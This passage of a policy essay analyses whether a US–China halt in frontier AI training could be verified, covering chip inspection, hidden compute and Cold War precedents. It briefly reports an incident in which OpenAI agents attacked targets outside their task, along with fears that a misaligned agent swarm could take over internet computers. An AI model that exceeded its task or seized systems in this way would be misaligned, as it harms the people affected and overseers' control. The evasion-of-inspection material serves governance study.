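That reasoning applies only partly to a halt. In the worked game, an honest government with C = 4 gets 0.60 if its rival believes it and both halt, and −0.09 if both race, so being believed is worth 0.69 to it. A government with C = 2 that plans to cheat gets 0.70 if its rival believes it and 0.21 if both race, so being believed is worth 0.49. The honest government gains more because it is more afraid of a joint race. A sunk cost of 0.6 would distinguish the two, because only the honest government would accept it. But 0.6 is more than half the value of winning the race outright, and few governments would give up that much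 to show they are honest.

A deposit is far cheaper. The government with C = 2 gains only 0.10 by cheating on a rival that halts, so if cheating were always caught, losing a deposit worth slightly more than that would be enough to deter it. An honest government would get its deposit back. If cheating had only an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be worth more than 0.20, and if nobody could catch it, no deposit would be large enough.

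Tying hands works the same way, except that a leader who breaks the promise risks embarrassment or political defeat instead of a deposit. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. A promise to halt might bind a president more tightly, because many voters want a halt for their own sake. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Chinese leaders face no comparable pressure at elections, so it would be harder for them to tie their hands this way.

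### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect all four signals. The first, the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to bind a state that may later be much stronger. A deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a state whose economy AI has transformed, and a reputation for keeping promises matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

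A proposal to keep chips abroad shows how hard it is to make a promise to stop believable. The United States would house many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Money held as collateral would eventually have to go back to its owner, who could then cheat, but chips could stay abroad indefinitely and remain useful. Governments would still have to agree on how many chips to send. A sufficiently powerful United States might also take them back by force, although it would have to attack its rival at the same moment.

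Companies already routinely rent computing power across borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Such contracts show that a company can make heavy use of chips its own government doesn't control, although they are not deposits.

The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change. New people take office, and the same people may want different things once domination is within reach. Inspectors can't predict these changes by counting chips. Patell and Guest suggest rules that are hard to repeal, a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force, and regular diplomacy that would renew the assurance and reveal changes in intentions.

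A halt is less vulnerable to shifts in power than a promise not to exploit a lead. As long as both countries really stop, neither gains the overwhelming power that would make its promises worthless, but a country that cheated for long enough would. Changes in a government's aims threaten a halt as much as they threaten the promise Patell and Guest discuss, since a halt of several years would have to last through at least one American presidential election.

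A state could make its promise believable by making it impossible to break. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Their examples include AI systems that would refuse to help attack another country, but developers do not yet know how to make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to know that the state had no other, secret system. For a halt, the nearest equivalent is to switch chips off or keep them where the other side can watch them, which requires inspection.

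### What inspectors could observe

A developer's report of what it is doing would not be enough to reassure a rival. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. The White House accord of September 2026 relies largely on self-policing, so it gives Beijing little assurance.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the most recent overall assessment, divides the work into three tasks: stopping known chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two technically feasible.

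New chips are the easiest to track because only a handful of companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could count chips and track them to registered data centers. If a factory refused inspection, the parties could halt its production. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but its factories are also large and few.

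Cameras and guarded gates at a registered data center could show whether anyone added or removed chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, since companies could still run existing models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways to check. Three are technical:

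- Security features built into the chips could keep a protected log of their work.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record the data that pass through, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure physical signs such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done.

The other three approaches rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each approach works independently, a state that cheats has to evade all of them.

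Training records connect several of these checks. A developer would declare which programs it had run and on what data. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. They would then add up how much computing the declared work required. If the power meters indicated much more computing than that, some work was missing from the records.

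Power use alone may not show whether a rival has stopped training AI, because climate simulations and financial models can look like training on a power meter, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Software can classify a chip's work from other data, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including when training is hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enter and leave a cluster of chips, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor, but leaves undeclared clusters to other methods.

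If inspectors cannot verify with enough certainty how chips are being used, they could insist that the chips be switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, would require this. Switching chips off is crude and expensive, but anyone can check that it has been done. The requirement would also give a government that wants to keep using its chips a reason to accept closer monitoring.

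### What could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, whose bank of cooling towers would look odd for its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

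Those figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They work from public research and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI has identified owners for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

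Two other estimates are well below a million chips, though both ranges extend above 100,000. Replying to people who think China would cheat, MIRI's governance team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape its proposed agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how America and China could agree to delay superintelligence. According to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof, if it began a year before the deal. Of 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. All the estimates involve a good deal of guesswork, but none of them supports a promise that inspectors would find everything.

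A rival that cheats could also spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty required registration only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so a rival could connect thousands of smaller, unregistered groups over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on the chips' memory. In the paper's simulations, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secret training and requires five times as many sites. An operation with tens of thousands of sites would need technicians to visit them all, and any technician might reveal it.

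#### Better algorithms

Research into algorithms is much harder to detect than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more computing power to test its discoveries.

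Gains in efficiency weaken any limit based on compute. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and that better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. The requirement would fall to 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Soon after that it would drop below 10,000, the level at which satellites begin to miss ordinary sites. The agreement would lose its best method of detection in a little over two years, even if nobody broke it. If the requirement fell by only 10% a year, this would take about 22 years.

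How long a halt can last may therefore depend on whether it slows research as well as training. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside AI companies, and software that searches a company's code for forbidden experiments. Checking is easier because few people can advance frontier AI, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Scher informally estimates that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But AI is taking over more of this research, and a state can copy an AI researcher and hide it much more easily than a human one. That would make a later agreement harder to check.

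### Finding out in time

Inspections can miss some violations as long as they reveal cheating before it yields an advantage the other side can't make up. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, held that the other side had to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material in about the time it would take to turn that material into a weapon, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. The agency's goal is to detect diversion within one month for material that could go into a weapon almost directly, three months for the same kind of material if it has been in a reactor, and a year for material that would need much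 more processing.

For AI, the equivalent deadline depends on how fast a secret project advances. Suppose two countries are level when they halt, and one of them cheats. Let r be the months of normal frontier progress that its secret project makes each month. By the time the honest country has discovered the project and restarted its own, it has fallen behind by

r × (detection time + response time).

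Suppose the secret project has 1/25 of a leading developer's compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimate, the project moves at a fifth of the developer's speed (r = 0.2). This figure is rough because the estimate came from a much smaller difference in compute. If detection takes 12 months and the response takes another three, the cheat gains 0.2 × 15 = 3 months of progress. An honest country that could recover from a gap of up to four months would be safe.

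The deadline shortens quickly as the secret project speeds up. The next table keeps the three-month response and the four-month limit.

| Progress of the secret project, r | Longest acceptable detection time |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months |
| 1 | 1 month |
| 1.5 | No inspection is fast enough |

A small hidden site would probably make slow progress. A country that secretly resumed training at a large registered data center would progress faster, but sensors there could raise the alarm within days. The worst case is a small hidden site whose AI greatly speeds up its own research, because it would be fast and hard to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's more hopeful calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

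The same inspections would reassure the United States more than China. With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be level with China even if China gained seven months of progress by cheating. Any American cheating would put China further behind, so China would have reason to demand faster detection or a larger deposit than the United States needed.

#### How inspection changes the rival's choice

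Timely detection also gives a rival less reason to cheat. Suppose the honest state might discover cheating early enough to restart, and that both states would then end up as if they had raced from the beginning. In the worked game, a government with C = 2 would normally cheat on a rival that halts. It keeps its promise if the chance of timely detection is above about 20%, because the risk of a joint race then probably outweighs the gain from cheating. The threshold is 45% for a government with C = 1 and 77% for one that doesn't fear a catastrophe at all (C = 0).

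The honest state needs less confidence as well, because it is less likely to suffer the full cost of betrayal.

| Chance of timely detection | C = 3.5 | C = 4 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 57% | 29% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 7% |

These effects depend on the honest state restarting its project if its rival keeps racing. Above C = 6.6, it would rather stay halted even then, so its threat to restart isn't credible. A government that greatly fears a catastrophe is more willing to trust its rival, but it can also be easier to exploit. It would need another way to penalize a broken promise, such as sanctions or a forfeited deposit.

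### Too intrusive, or too late

Skeptics object that no great power would allow its rival's inspectors near its most valuable computers. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory during much of the Cold War. An inspector in an AI data center might steal a model or learn how the armed forces use it, and a complete register of chips would also be a list of targets for sabotage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) says that checks on some uses of AI, especially in weapons and other mobile devices, face severe political obstacles.

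Inspectors could verify a halt in training without examining weapons, and some checks reveal much less than others. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing sensitive data on jointly secured computers that report only whether a developer has kept the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring. Switching chips off reveals almost nothing about the models they ran. These measures reduce the risk of spying, but they can't hide where a country keeps its registered chips.

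MIRI argues that governments would accept intrusive inspections if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and might even threaten to destroy the data centers of a country that refused. This may be true, but governments that afraid would also need the least confidence that their rivals would keep a promise to stop. Inspection matters most to governments that fear a catastrophe enough to want a joint halt but not enough to rely heavily on trust. It is much less certain that these governments would let inspectors in.

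The other objection is that the technology will come too late. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until engineers substantially improve them. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment is one or two years away, whereas MIRI expects the most advanced chip-based controls to take years to develop and secure. Meanwhile, as algorithms improve, a cheat has fewer chips to hide.

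Governments could start verifying an agreement before the best equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation, and inspectors could confirm that chips were off with existing technology. An early agreement could rely on those methods and allow more computing as better sensors became available. Governments could also prepare for verification before reaching any agreement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

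According to the preface to a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. If an official demands certainty before any halt, no inspection can provide it. But in the worked game, a state needs to be only 76% sure, even at C = 3.5.

A long halt would raise a problem that inspections alone can't solve. After several years without frontier training, nobody would know what a secret project could do with hidden chips, so nobody could say how quickly inspectors had to find it. MIRI mentions the possibility of a closely supervised international project that would use only as many chips as a cheat might have, to learn how far a cheat could get. MIRI has mixed feelings about the idea because the supervised project could lose control of what it built.

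## Whether rivals have held back in parallel

Inspection makes a promise to stop easier to believe, but the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes held back without inspectors. Three cases show how this restraint turned out and what the side that moved first lost by it.

| | Who moved first | What the other side could check | Who broke the promise | What the first mover lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
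| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | The Soviet Union, followed by a joint stop | Tests in the atmosphere, but not small ones underground | The Soviet Union | Six months of Soviet testing in 1958 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union | Very little |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The United States | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Perhaps Russia, in part | Weapons it hardly needed |

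### The nuclear test moratorium

On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing but would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. American officials dismissed this as propaganda and went ahead with a large test series of their own. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 30, after a six-month unilateral halt that had achieved nothing directly.

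President Eisenhower had already made a different offer. On August 22 he proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would open, and renew the halt annually if an inspection system was taking shape. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land could detect explosions as small as roughly five kilotons. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its pledge, but he kept to it, and none of the three powers held another nuclear test for nearly three years.

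The monitoring posts never opened. Each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. These would have revealed an explosion in the atmosphere but could have missed a small one underground. In 1959, American scientists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The United States also ran experiments that came close to being nuclear tests. In a 1987 report for the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt described 35 secret experiments from 1960 and 1961 in which researchers set off ordinary explosives around nuclear material. The largest released nuclear energy equal to less than half a pound of TNT, and the government did not count the experiments as tests.

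The United States and the Soviet Union both weakened their promises not to test nuclear weapons before either broke them. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that testing would resume, overruling the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and tested on September 1. It set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history.

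The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere. It could tolerate the delay because it had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had about 2,500. Even so, President Kennedy vowed in a March 1962 speech "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", and argued that top scientists in a free society would not stay on standby for a test that might never come. A government that halted AI training would face the same difficulty, since its researchers could take other jobs and be slow to return.

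Fifteen months after that speech, Kennedy made a similar but narrower offer, saying that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others held back too. In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions by itself, but they continued to test underground.

### Nixon and biological weapons

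On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He limited American research to defense, ordered the stockpile destroyed, and extended the renunciation to toxins a few months later. The historian Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) why the decision was fairly easy. The weapons worked slowly and depended on the weather, so officials doubted that commanders would want to use them. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This last reason also applies to AI, since a leading developer that stops leaves its followers less to copy.

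In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons program and greatly enlarged it after signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) traces how the country built a network of institutes that looked civilian, and which together with the military's laboratories employed tens of thousands of people.

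The Soviet program stayed largely hidden for about 16 years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American suspicions remained unproven. Western governments learned the program's true size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's renunciation was sincere, but they had no way to check it.

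AEI's writers used this example to argue against the call for a pause in 2023. It supports the first premise of the argument against a halt but gives little support to the third. The United States fell far behind in biological weapons for two decades, yet its security hardly suffered, because its nuclear forces still deterred an attack.

Detecting a violation that late would be disastrous in AI. Suppose a country could tolerate falling four months behind and needed three months to restart its project after discovering a violation. If discovery took 16 years, the rival's secret project would have to progress no faster than about a fiftieth of the normal speed to stay within that limit.

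### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The third case began with a fear similar to that of losing control of AI. In August 1991 Communist hard-liners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials worried about who would end up controlling the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the disintegrating country. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to do the same.

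Gorbachev responded in eight days with very similar steps and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By mid-1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and Moscow had moved the tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics to Russia. Susan Koch, a former Defense Department official, explains in a 2012 study for the National Defense University that American officials preferred reciprocal announcements because a treaty would have taken too long and small warheads are very hard to count.

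Nobody verified the destruction of the warheads, and doubts persisted. In 2004 a State Department official said that Russia had probably not kept all its promises, and Russia still has far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States. But Bush lost little even if Moscow cheated. The Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe had collapsed, so American short-range weapons in Germany could have hit only Germany or newly friendly countries. Both governments also kept their long-range missiles. Getting Soviet weapons into fewer and safer places was worth more to Washington than the weapons it gave up.

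### Where the likeness to AI fails

The weapons the United States gave up in 1969 and 1991 were of modest value to it, and few would say the same of frontier AI. The test moratorium is the closest match because both militaries badly wanted to test, and it is also the only one of these cases that ended in open resumption.

In all three cases the side that lost ground still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that halted its AI project would too, unless AI progress became so fast that a rival could disarm it. But a rival might gain more by cheating on AI, because a system that improves AI research might speed up the next discovery, which the deadlier strain of anthrax made by Soviet biologists did not do. A year of secret work on AI could therefore be more dangerous than 16 years of secret work on biological weapons.

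A test ban also restricts weapons design more tightly than a halt in training would restrict AI. Engineers could design a radically new warhead on paper, but no general would have relied on it without a test explosion. During a halt, AI researchers could still try out new ideas on small models and find better ways to use existing ones while they waited for it to end. Any country with the right instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, whereas training looks from outside much like any other heavy computing.

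The Cold War governments also owned the weapons they stopped building or testing. Washington would have to restrain private companies with investors and customers, and some of those companies would lose a great deal of money. That makes a halt harder to order, but it might make one easier for Beijing to see, because the companies would have to explain it to their shareholders.

History therefore helps only a little in judging the argument's first premise, that a rival would carry on. The Soviet Union matched restraint when it gave up little by doing so or when both sides could see a violation, and it cheated on a treaty when it stood to gain and had no chance of being caught. A country could gain much more by breaking a halt in frontier AI than in any of these cases, so the ability to detect violations would matter even more.

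### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Most current proposals aim to slow development rather than stop it. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reported that by the next day the statement had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

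The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted the US government to help develop tools for pacing, but didn't propose a speed limit, a date or a list of countries. The tools would have to include ways for governments to check on one another, so the signatories were in effect asking for inspection before any promise to slow down. With the test moratorium, the promise came first, and Kennedy concluded that this had been a mistake.

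Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that Sam Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Altman did not treat the letter as a protest against management. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. By his account, the fear of falling behind China, which is used as an argument against slowing down, is itself one of the causes of the danger.

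### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July break-in at the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

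He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order if necessary:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
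2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to the first step, letting in outside evaluators, and has since begun working with them. A company can do this alone without falling behind, because evaluators observe its work and don't have to slow it. Only the later steps would limit how fast AI develops, but the first matters for them because a rival has no reason to believe in a slowdown that nobody outside the company can confirm. Amodei did not propose Chinese evaluators, though, and the Chinese government might not be satisfied with ones invited in by an American company.

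Amodei thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He had seen less point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how powerful ones might go wrong. This changes the comparison in the fourth premise, because the time gained by restraint is more useful when researchers have dangerous behavior to study. Giving up a month of lead could therefore be worthwhile in 2026 even if it was not in 2023.

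In November Amodei called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. Only the first reason depends on China. A joint halt that both sides could verify would answer it, but the other two would still count against stopping.

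In early December, Amodei sounded a little more open to a halt. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he thought a temporary one might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last. He preferred a mix of national rules, export controls on chips and limits on distillation.

### Seeking restraint while tightening chip controls

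In November, Amodei described the third step of his plan for China as seeking coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

A sensible reason to combine chip controls with restraint is that a larger lead lets the United States hold back for longer without being overtaken. But the controls also make restraint less attractive to China. A joint halt in training would freeze the gap between the two countries' models while the controls kept widening the gap in chips. China would come out of the halt as far behind as before and with less chance of catching up. Chinese leaders concerned with relative position would then have stronger grounds than American officials for the same objection to a halt.

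Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to count under a later agreement. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought China was many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

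On Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders were friendly, but the disputes about AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Coordination among democracies can cause similar trouble. That same Monday, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Amodei's second step may therefore make the third harder unless China can see a way to join.

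Linking the two policies could reduce the conflict. Washington could promise not to tighten the controls further while a verified halt lasted, and to tighten them if China broke it. The United States would keep its current advantage, and China would gain something by stopping. Amodei has not proposed this, and it would be hard to defend in Congress, where many members already consider the controls too weak.

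### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to start their own talks at a summit in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed the session, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, but did not describe what the officials discussed.

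Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

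The official statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in small ways. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the next exchange would be "by November", while the Chinese government referred to an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue these exchanges but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

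Trump soon cast doubt on how far cooperation would go. On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down joint safety work despite the progress at the summit, the same week he presented the voluntary accord with six American companies. But he did not cancel the dialogue. In November, Bessent was still describing it as important work begun at the president's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The administration seems willing to talk to China about accidents but not to share responsibility for preventing them.

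#### The incident channel

The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. Two months after the announcement, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

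Chinese participants saw the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects for the November talks: how to grade risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control; which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a government that fails to report one; and how to give China and other countries a larger role in international discussions of AI. It quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying there had been too little time for specifics in September.

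A working channel could help the two sides prepare for restraint, though it would not itself restrain either of them. If Washington told Beijing about an accident in detail, Chinese leaders would have evidence of danger that did not come from a newspaper or a company's essay. If both sides reported frankly, each would also get some practice in judging whether the other tells the truth. But the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963 contributed little to the test ban they signed less than seven weeks later, which had taken five years to negotiate.

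#### Whether the November talks took place

There is no clear public sign that the November round happened. On November 17 the governments had still not announced a date. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, who also wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. The officials may have met without announcing it, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

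#### Human control of military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced another understanding, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" but later of "major" operations, which would allow much more automation. In the Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

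Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and insisted in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He is right that the understanding puts neither country at a competitive disadvantage. Both armed forces want humans to approve major attacks anyway, and neither country has to develop its models more slowly.

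None of these agreements limits AI development, so a company in either country could train a model of any size without breaking them. The voluntary September accord and the July letter don't limit it either. Amodei's second and third steps could limit it, but no government has adopted them.

### What a conditional halt would look like

A government that wanted more than talks but would not stop alone indefinitely could try a conditional halt. Eisenhower's offer of 1958 suggests the order of events:

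1. One government announces that its developers will stop training more capable models for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and says what it expects from its rival.
2. The rival orders a matching stop by a set date. If it does not, the first government resumes.
3. Inspectors begin to check both countries, starting with the largest known data centers.
4. Before the period ends, the two governments either renew the halt or resume training on an agreed date.

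Concern about relative gains is strongest between the first step and the second, when only the first government has stopped. The end date limits its loss. The table shows what might happen to a seven-month American lead if China takes two months to respond and, in each month that it trains freely, covers a month of earlier American progress. In the cheating cases, a secret project moves at a fifth of that speed, and the United States can restart as soon as the halt ends.

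| How the halt turns out | Months of lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| China never matches it, and the United States needs another month to restart | 3 | 4 |
| China matches it but cheats until the six months are over | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| China matches it and cheats through one six-month renewal as well | 4 | 3 |
| China matches it honestly, then resumes openly, and the United States needs three months to restart | 5 | 2 |

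The first two months, when China trains in the open, account for most of the loss if it cheats only until the six months are over, and for half if it also cheats through a renewal. If the United States led by only two and a half months, an unanswered offer would leave it half a month behind.

Washington could avoid most of the loss from stopping first by naming a later starting date and stopping only if China agreed to stop on the same day. Eisenhower did roughly that when he announced his offer ten weeks in advance. But such an offer requires no sacrifice until the rival accepts it, so it is a less convincing signal than stopping first. Bush could act first in 1991 because he hardly needed what he gave up. A government with a comfortable lead might stop a few weeks before its rival, but one with a narrow lead would do better to insist on a common date.

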